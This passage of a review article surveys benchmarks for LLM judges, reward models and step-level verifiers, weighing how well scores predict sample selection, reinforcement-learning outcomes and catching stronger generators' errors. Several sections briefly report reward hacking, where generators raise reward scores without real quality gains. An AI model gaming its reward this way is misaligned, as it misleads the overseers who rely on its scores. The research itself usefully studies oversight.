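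The other difference is the averaging. Tan and colleagues count every pair equally, while the 93.3% is the average of the four subject scores, which gives the 42 coding pairs as much weight as the 154 knowledge pairs. This can change a score by several points. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists o1-preview at 79.3% instead of 75.4%, although its subject scores are unchanged. Averaging o3-mini's subject scores the same way raises its early 2025 score from 80.9% to 86.2%.

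The new system improved on o3-mini mostly in knowledge, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 94.0%. Accuracy rose less in reasoning, from 89.8% to 96.3%, barely changed in mathematics, from 87.5% to 88.6%, and fell in coding, from 100% to 94.4%. The knowledge questions are exam questions from a public test, so a judge that knows the answer can pick the response that ends with it without finding the error in the other one.

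The judging procedure also affects accuracy. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on all 620 pairs from GPT-4o and Claude. When it scored the answers directly from one to ten, it agreed with the labels 75.8% of the time. Scoring by weighted criteria and combining the result with the direct score raised this to about 82%. Claude's harder pairs and the different scoring rules may each explain part of the gap to 93.3%. Even so, with direct scoring alone, the newer Qwen3.5-35B reached 87.4% and the nine-billion-parameter version reached 82.7%. Some of the progress since 2024 therefore comes from better models rather than elaborate procedures.

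Reward models have improved less. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), most of them score between 53% and 66%, and the best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores 73.4%. Jia and colleagues list another model in the same series at 80.0%. They also used Qwen3-8B, without further training, as a judge in their own system. It scored 89.5%, 16 points more than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is built on it. The tie rule helps the judge here, but the judge can also work through the problem before deciding, while a reward model of this kind has to produce a number immediately. Published scores for the same reward model can also differ. ArmoRM scores 53.2% in one of these papers and 59.7% in the other.

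Training a judge for the task doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Tan and colleagues found that Skywork's training added almost 13 points to a small Llama model and five to a large one. But across JudgeBench and three other benchmarks, *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialized judges, even large ones, don't consistently beat general models, and that the order of the answers influences most of them.

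The rise in scores shows that evaluators have largely caught up with the mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024, but it gives little evidence about how they handle the mistakes of current generators, which wrote none of the answers. Because the pairs stayed the same while the judges improved, scores would have risen even if newer generators had become harder to judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats "future-proofing" as a separate problem for judges trained on grading data. Researchers could build a current version of JudgeBench by running the same pipeline on a current generator, but they would need harder questions, since a strong model would answer many of the old ones correctly every time.

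### Do close pairs matter?

Some researchers doubt that hard pairs deserve so much attention. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), Brocai and Becker argue that when developers use a judge to rank texts or models, mistakes on nearly equal pairs do little damage. Under the Bradley-Terry model they use, if two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the better one should win 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the other is hardly surprising. If they differ by 3, the better one should win 95% of the time, so a wrong verdict is strong evidence of a bad judge. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the verdicts, by exactly the difference in strength, which is 0.1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

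Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs but erred on different kinds of pairs. Judges that erred mainly on nearly equal pairs recovered the human ranking well. Rankings got worse as more of a judge's errors fell on clearly unequal pairs.

Brocai and Becker had six small models compare 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs. The rate was 9% for the quarter of pairs closest in rank and 46% for the quarter furthest apart. Its final ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. They repeated the test with student essays. Across both sets of texts, a judge's consistency on the pairs furthest apart had a correlation of 0.90 with the quality of its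 ranking. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which was not statistically significant with only 12 results.

Newer and larger models also have trouble with close cases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checks whether a judge's choice between two answers seen together matches the scores it gives them separately. GPT-5-Chat was among the more consistent judges but still did poorly on the hard set. By Brocai and Becker's reasoning, poor performance on close cases need not ruin a ranking, as long as the judge handles the clear cases well.

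The objection is much weaker against JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong. The two answers differ greatly in value even if a judge can't see the difference, whereas two essays can be hard to rank because they are about equally good. Brocai and Becker accept that their point matters less for tasks such as mathematics and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

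Errors on hard pairs cancel out in a ranking only if they don't favor one side. Suppose one generator makes obvious mistakes and another makes the same number of subtle ones. A judge that catches only the obvious mistakes will rank the second generator higher, and more comparisons will make that result look more certain. Averaging verdicts over both answer orders doesn't remove errors that the judge makes in both orders, as Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge did on almost a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs.

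## What reward-model benchmarks measure and what they predict

JudgeBench tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer from a pair of exam answers, but developers mainly use reward models to select samples and to train generators. Training runs are expensive, so developers want a benchmark that predicts which reward model will work best. A reward model's accuracy on labeled responses predicts fairly well how it will perform at selecting samples, but it is a poor predictor of how well the model will work for training.

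### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The first widely used test was *RewardBench*, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. Its pairs cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Some rejected responses have a subtle but checkable flaw, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

By 2025 the best reward models scored about 94% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested leading reward models in Chinese, on about 2,500 prompts for which people had ranked five responses each. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the human rankings on about 75% of pairs, compared with 93.8% on RewardBench. Differences in language and taste probably explain part of the drop. Developers may also have fitted their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this because, for reward models they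 had trained themselves, scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed more closely than they did for other developers' models.

RM-Bench (2024) reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the length and style of the responses, so a reward model that favors long, neatly formatted answers fails when the wrong answer is longer and neater. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), also from 2024, tests reward models on users' votes between chatbots and on right and wrong answers to questions from five existing tests. Its developers also compared reward models' scores with the results of actual training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) points out that this training used direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas in reinforcement learning the generator keeps writing new ones.

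Malik and colleagues also object that developers use PPE's five tests to measure finished generators, so its questions may have leaked into the models' development. For RewardBench 2 (2025), they took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. In five of the six domains, a reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones. The table shows results for the paper's best reward model, from Skywork, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge.

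| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Math | 183 | Its answer is correct | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request it should decline | 96.7% | 88.1% |
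| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain contains questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two checks. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 9 points, "green" 5 and "brown" 4. It passes the first check but fails the second, because the four-point gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the one-point gap between "green" and "brown". A generator trained on these scores would gain more by switching from "green" to "red", which are both right, than by replacing the wrong answer "brown" with "green".

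The average gives every domain equal weight, so the 160 prompts on precise instructions count as much as the 495 on focus. With so few prompts, the 66.3% score on precise instructions has a margin of error of about seven points. The reward model would get that score if it recognized the right response on only 55% of these prompts and guessed evenly among the four responses on the rest. Yet Malik and colleagues labeled the responses with ordinary programs, which can check such things as whether a text contains the letter "u".

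Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because each question has three wrong responses instead of one. A reward model that is right on 93% of pairs would beat all three wrong responses only 80% of the time if its errors were independent. Lai and colleagues split the four-way questions into pairs, leaving out the Ties domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 90.1% of the pairs correctly, about ten points more than it scores on the same domains in the four-way format. So perhaps half of the 20-point drop comes from the extra wrong responses rather than harder material.

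The 84.1% is the best average in the 2025 paper, but it may no longer be the record, since Ai2's *Reward Bench* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face links to a live leaderboard. Among newer judges, GPT-5 (in its chat form) scored 93.4% on the paired version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.1%, but these scores can't be compared with the 84.1% because the formats differ.

### Selecting samples and training a generator

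Malik and colleagues first tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models do at best-of-N selection. A small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests covering skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

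Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak generator. When they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 responses were right, so the choice of reward model mattered less. The 0.87 figure is therefore little evidence about selection among a strong generator's outputs, where mistakes are rarer and may be harder to spot.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same generator with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Before training, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

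| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the generator's own lineage, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the same lineage, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from another lineage (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three that learned from deliberately flipped preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

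(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

The nine matching reward models differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but training with any of them brought the generator to a score of about 60. The three from the Llama Instruct lineage had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and picked the best samples, but the generator barely improved when trained with them. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE also rank the three Llama Instruct reward models highest.

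Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the result of training is 0.72. Without the three trained on flipped preferences, it is −0.72. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the general relationship, because there are few reward models and Malik and colleagues picked them to differ. But the reversal shows that a benchmark can identify terrible reward models and still be useless or misleading for choosing among decent ones.

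### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that always ranks responses correctly will always pick the best one. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Training makes a response more likely if it scores above the generator's average and less likely if it scores below, and the change is larger the further the score is from that average. When all the responses have nearly the same score, the generator hardly changes.

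Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread with the reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a generator $f$ and a reward model $r$, it is

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x))^2\right],$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of the generator's responses. Suppose the generator writes a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. A reward model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16, and one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise quality by a fixed amount, and the bound grows as the variance to the power of −1/3. In this example, the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the second reward model.

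Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant raises their variance, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance if it mainly distinguishes between responses that the generator almost never writes. Another generator may write those responses often, so no reward model is best for every generator. In experiments with four public reward models, which one improved quality most depended on the generator.

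Razin and colleagues also trained five reward models for a generator with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They varied how much of the training data came from the generator itself. The reward model trained only on the generator's responses correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs of those responses and 63.0% of pairs from an existing dataset of other models' responses. The one trained only on the dataset correctly ranked 58.7% of the generator's pairs and 76.2% of the dataset's. A benchmark with fixed responses would favor the second reward model, although it is worse at judging what the generator writes. Reward models like the second trained the generator poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which scores rise but quality doesn't.

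A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave scores in a narrow range, and the generator improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. The increase in quality early in training correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth model, which was artificial, and Razin and colleagues don't argue that accuracy is harmful. Variance and accuracy combined gave the best prediction, at 0.94. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and quality sometimes fell.

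Some reward-model errors can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a generator with one excellent response worth 1, one mediocre response worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. If the generator writes the mediocre response far more often than the excellent one, training first makes the mediocre response more likely, and the generator can get stuck producing it for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay, but an accuracy benchmark would count that score as a mistake.

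Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified generator, but they saw something similar when they trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Giving credit only for satisfying both could get it to learn both. (The effect wasn't universal, and in some cases half credit worked better.)

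### Benchmark and training results in 2026

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from early 2026, describes the link between reward models' accuracy and training results as poorly understood. Shang and colleagues trained four small generators with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains with the reward models' accuracy. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the generator's average, since training won't usually reinforce those responses. This version generally predicted the gains better, but every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

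Lai and colleagues used two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict, to train the same eight-billion-parameter generator in separate runs. The reward models scored similarly on the paired version of RewardBench 2, with 87.9% for Qwen3-14B and 88.5% for RRM-32B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the generator improved when trained with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B.

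They attribute this to RRM-32B often picking the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies but gives that reply's bullet points as the reason. A generator trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points. When the models' verdicts on RewardBench 2 were correct, their reasoning failed to match a reference explanation in 36.7% of cases for RRM-32B and 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

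Across the reward models Lai and colleagues tried, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with training results. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasoning also matched, the correlation rose to 0.92. The difference rests on a handful of reward models, some of which they had trained to give matching reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for RewardBench 2 and judged what matched them, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with Gemini.

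General benchmarks can also miss personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's criteria. The highest accuracy in any of its three subject areas was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash. This is weak evidence that evaluators are incompetent, because in the main test they saw neither the user's history nor the criteria. Adding the history directly to the prompt lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its earlier level, when another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria.

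Ma and colleagues also compared their benchmark's ranking of six reward models with how the models ranked in actual use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalized tests did worse, at 0.14 or below. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of training results, but these figures don't support that claim.

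### Reward-model scores as evidence of evaluator lag

RewardBench 2 mostly tests reward models on mistakes made by models from 2024. The strongest models that wrote its wrong responses include the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the safety domain also uses responses from much weaker models. As on JudgeBench, a high score is therefore little evidence that a reward model can recognize the mistakes of current models.

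Some of the mistakes are also artificial. For more than half of the factuality questions, Malik and colleagues used responses from models they had told to insert subtle errors. Reward models caught these more easily than errors that models made on their own. In the focus domain, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, which a strong model would seldom do by accident. Skywork's 98.4% in that domain raises its average but doesn't show much about the errors that would matter most to whether evaluators fall behind the models they evaluate.

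A low score is more informative. A reward model that often fails to pick the right response among those written by 2024 generators has a real weakness, even if newer generators make different mistakes. But the weakness may be specific to reward models. Skywork's model scores 66.3% on precise instructions that a program can check. In math, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats it by 12 points, so a reward model can score much lower than the best available evaluator. A four-way test also doesn't measure how often a reward model catches errors, because it only checks how the model ranks responses.

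Building reward models from better generators can make them better, which would help evaluators keep up. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8, compared with 64.9 for one built from the same model before instruction training. In math, their best seven-billion-parameter reward models, built from Qwen models, beat a 70-billion-parameter one built from Llama. But a newer generator doesn't always produce a better reward model. In Skywork's V2 series, the reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1, almost six points more than the one built from the newer Qwen3-8B.

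A reward model built from the newest generator could also overrate that generator's answers, including its mistakes. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked the responses of eight generators to 977 prompts, and found that reward models tended to rank responses from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did.

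## Finding the first wrong step

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a generator may guess the answer and write a justification that doesn't hold. An evaluator that checks only the answer will approve such a solution, and training on its grades will reinforce the faulty reasoning. Step-level benchmarks test whether an evaluator can find the first wrong step in a solution.

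### Correct answers with faulty steps

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with correct final answers contain errors. Twelve open-weight models wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets, and people with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each, if there was one. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The share rose with difficulty for every model. The benchmark leaves out the roughly 30% of solutions on which the annotators couldn't agree, and the models were Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

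The evaluator answers with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. In one problem, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly subtracts a full turn to get 208°. It then gets 28° instead of 152° by assuming that θ and 180° − θ have the same cosine. Their cosines actually have opposite signs, so the evaluator should give the number of the step that makes this assumption. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because later steps may apply correct algebra to a wrong value, which makes them hard to label as right or wrong.

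Each evaluator is scored on the share of flawed solutions in which it correctly identifies the first wrong step and the share of error-free solutions in which it reports no error. Its overall score is a strict version of balanced F1, since it gets no credit for noticing an error but naming the wrong step.

| Evaluator | Average score, all four sets | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: error-free solutions recognized |
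|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (process reward model) | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 42.1 | 14.0% | 41.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.1 | 32.0% | 0.8% |

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did far better than the rest. Among the weak evaluators, Llama-3.1-8B reported an error in almost every solution, including the sound ones, while Math-Shepherd accepted most sound solutions but found few first errors. Training a model to solve mathematics didn't make it good at checking solutions. The specialized Qwen2.5-Math-72B found 19% of the first errors on Omni-MATH, while the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size found 37%.

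### How process reward models learn to grade steps

Process reward models did badly on ProcessBench even though grading steps is all they do. One reason is how developers get the training labels. The most direct way is to pay people to label steps, as OpenAI did for PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labeled steps. This is expensive, so many developers estimate the labels instead. To label a step, they have a generator complete the solution several times from that step. The step's value is the fraction of completions that reach the correct final answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75.

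Zheng and colleagues see two problems with these estimates. First, they depend on the generator that writes the completions. A strong generator can recover from a mistake that a weak one can't, so the estimates may not hold for another model's steps. Second, completions can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This happens more often on hard problems, so the labels are less reliable there. Three reward models trained in roughly this way averaged between 26 and 32 on ProcessBench and scored below 25 on both olympiad-level sets. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5.

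The choice of cutoff explains little of the shortfall. Some process reward models output a number, which the tester turns into a verdict using a cutoff. Zheng and colleagues used the cutoff that worked best on grade-school problems. Choosing the best cutoff for OlympiadBench raised Skywork-PRM-7B's score there only from 22.9 to 27.1.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a process reward model can also be trained without any labels. For each possible position of the first error, the method puts a minus sign after that step and a plus sign after every earlier one, then measures the probability a language model assigns to those signs. It scores several solutions together, which makes the estimates more reliable, and trains the reward model to pick the positions with the highest scores. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the language model, the trained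 reward model averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, 11 points more than using the probabilities for each solution separately. But Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct itself had averaged about 50 when Zheng and colleagues just prompted it to write a critique.

A reward model that finds errors more accurately isn't necessarily better at choosing answers. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten process reward models, including their own, choose among eight answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gave to each problem. Averaged over three tests, all ten had an accuracy between 60.0% and 60.8%, although at least one of the eight answers was correct for 69.1% of problems. A model that averages 26.6 on ProcessBench scored 60.0%, and one that averages 56.5 scored 60.4%. To choose well, a reward model only has to score a solution with the right answer highest, which it can do without locating the errors in the others.

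The reinforcement learning results were less uniform. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a reward model trained on human labels, reward hacking set in and training collapsed within 50 iterations. This didn't happen with the unsupervised reward model. With another generator, both reward models eventually failed, and Gadetsky and colleagues can't fully explain the difference.

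Most process reward models are also given only the steps up to the one they are grading. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the later steps and its own earlier verdicts too. In the paper's analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the model misidentified the first wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. The paper's 14-billion-parameter model averaged 75.8 on ProcessBench, 12 points below o1-mini, a model from 2024.

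### Planted errors

PRMBench, from 2025, tests evaluators on errors that a language model has inserted into correct solutions from PRM800K. It contains about 6,200 cases with 83,000 steps. Inserting errors makes labeling easier, because the developers know where each error is. But Pandit and colleagues point out that inserted errors may not resemble the ones that generators make.

The two benchmarks rank evaluators differently. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues list, o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench but by two on PRMBench, 68.8 to 66.8. Skywork-PRM-7B trails the model trained on PRM800K by 14 points on ProcessBench but leads it by almost seven on PRMBench. The benchmarks differ in more than the origin of their errors, since PRMBench also requires a verdict on every step and covers flaws in simplicity as well as soundness. Still, a good score on PRMBench is weak evidence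 that an evaluator can find the errors generators make on their own.

### Proofs by frontier models

For Hard2Verify, published in October 2025, Pandit and colleagues wanted natural errors by the strongest generators of the time, so they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads and the Putnam, a North American university competition. They kept 200 solutions, and 78.5% of these were to open-ended problems, which often asked for a proof. An evaluator couldn't pass on those by remembering the answer.

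A team of 52 annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded the 1,860 steps. Each solution took 90 minutes to grade on average and then went through three rounds of review. The whole effort took more than 500 hours. The annotators marked a step wrong if it lacked adequate justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. They found 58% of the steps correct, but only about a fifth of the solutions were correct throughout, including four of Claude's 72.

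Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 for finding first errors on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The Hard2Verify score is imprecise because it appears to come from only 100 solutions. Pandit and colleagues used the other 100 to choose the reward models' cutoffs, and the published rates are consistent with this model recognizing 10 of 18 error-free solutions and finding 23 of 82 first errors. Better generators may account for only part of the drop, because Hard2Verify also has harder problems and stricter grading.

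The table shows how some of the 29 evaluators did. For the last two columns, they had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none.

| Evaluator | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Error-free solutions recognized | First errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.6% | 49.4% |
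| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 81.0% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.9% | 36.0% | 88.1% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 92.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 97.6% | 1.3% |

The weaker models in the table also approve most of the wrong steps. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench but found the first error in only two of 158 flawed solutions here. Some of the errors evaluators missed are gaps in the argument rather than false statements. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out. The open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B approved both steps.

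The grading rule makes some of the catch rates look worse. The flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps each, and some are wrong only because they rely on an earlier error. An evaluator that overlooks the first error and accepts the later steps because they are consistent with it can miss all five. The last column avoids this problem by counting each solution once, and the weakest models do badly there too.

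Some process reward models failed differently. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, approved 75% of the wrong steps but only 52% of the correct ones.

The wording of the task affected the results. When evaluators graded every step and the researchers took the first one marked wrong, GPT-5's balanced F1 for first errors rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that grading every step makes a model check more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well.

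Longer reasoning helped all three models that Pandit and colleagues tested. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20b, from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 76.3 to 85.8 for GPT-5. Taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20b brought no meaningful gain. They argue that an evaluator has to work through a proof in order, so spending more time on each step helps more than making several rushed judgments.

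Voting also makes an evaluator more consistent, so it becomes even more likely to miss errors that a single check usually misses. If a quick check has a 60% chance of noticing an error, a majority of 15 independent checks will notice it 79% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will notice it only 21% of the time.

### Whose errors are harder to catch

Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators grade one another's work. Each cell gives the share of wrong steps the evaluator caught, with the share of correct steps it accepted in parentheses.

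| Evaluator | Steps by Claude Sonnet 4 | Steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Steps by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8% (95.9%) | 24.9% (98.9%) | 25.1% (98.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% (87.6%) | 74.6% (92.9%) | 78.4% (85.1%) |
| GPT-5 | 80.5% (94.3%) | 74.0% (92.1%) | 79.4% (96.2%) |

Claude caught 62% of the wrong steps in its own work but only about 25% in the work of the two stronger generators. Developers who kept Claude as their evaluator while moving to a better generator would have missed far more errors. GPT-5 caught between 74% and 81% of the wrong steps, whichever model wrote them. So an evaluator as strong as the best generators was available at the time.

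The smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret. Gemini caught a smaller share of its own errors than of the other models' errors. Pandit and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves, but they also suggest that Gemini's errors may be slightly harder for any model to catch. GPT-5 did no better on Gemini's errors than Gemini did, so Gemini had no special difficulty with its own work. The five-point difference could also be due to chance, because the rates imply that Gemini wrote only 181 wrong steps, many of them in the same solutions.

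### Random guessing and the line of equality

Pandit and colleagues also use 50 as the guessing level for finding first errors, and describe process reward models as far below it. But an evaluator there has to pick one step out of about nine, so guessing earns much less. Suppose an evaluator knows nothing, reports "no error" a quarter of the time and otherwise names a step at random. With nine steps, it recognizes 25% of error-free solutions and finds the first error in one out of 12 flawed ones, which gives a balanced F1 of 12.5:

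$$\frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{12}}{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{12}} = 0.125.$$

Reporting "no error" either more or less often would lower the score. Favoring the positions where errors usually start could raise it, but not close to 50. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score of 37.3 is therefore about three times the guessing level. Llama-3.3-70B's score of 2.5 is below that level because the model almost always reports no error.

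Pandit and colleagues also conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators. They had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each grade their own solutions, then plotted the share of steps a model had written correctly and the share it had graded correctly. At most points in the plot, the share graded correctly was higher.

But an evaluator that approves every step lands exactly on that line. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, it grades 60% of the steps correctly. An evaluator lands above the line if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones. Llama-3.3-70B does this on the benchmark as a whole, even though it catches only a tenth of the wrong steps. It grades 61.4% of the steps correctly, while 58.1% of them are correct. The plot shows that the three models grade their work better than they would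 by approving every step, which is a much weaker result than showing that verifying is easier than solving.

Whether a verifier can be less capable than the generator depends on the verifier. Claude's low catch rate on the stronger models' work is evidence that a verifier must be at least as capable as the generator. But gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, caught 57% of all the wrong steps, compared with Claude's 44%.

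### First mistakes in agent runs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Its steps are harder to grade than those of a proof, because a reasonable action may make no progress. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a neutral label for steps such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. People labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of five models.

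The best of 20 evaluators, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly but was right about the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The second figure overstates how often it found an error, because a run without errors counts as a success if the evaluator reports none. This can inflate that figure a lot, as on one group of tasks where Llama-3.1-8B labeled only 34.6% of the steps correctly but was right about the first error in 53.6% of runs. The best proprietary and open-weight evaluators both leaned towards approving steps, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often depends on what the agent does later.

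Step grades can still help with choosing among runs. Fan and colleagues had evaluators pick one of eight runs for each question in GAIA, a test of research tasks. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode judged only whether each run had succeeded, it picked a correct run for 56.6% of the questions. When it also used its step grades, this rose to 64.2%. Coverage was 77.4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the gain would be four questions.

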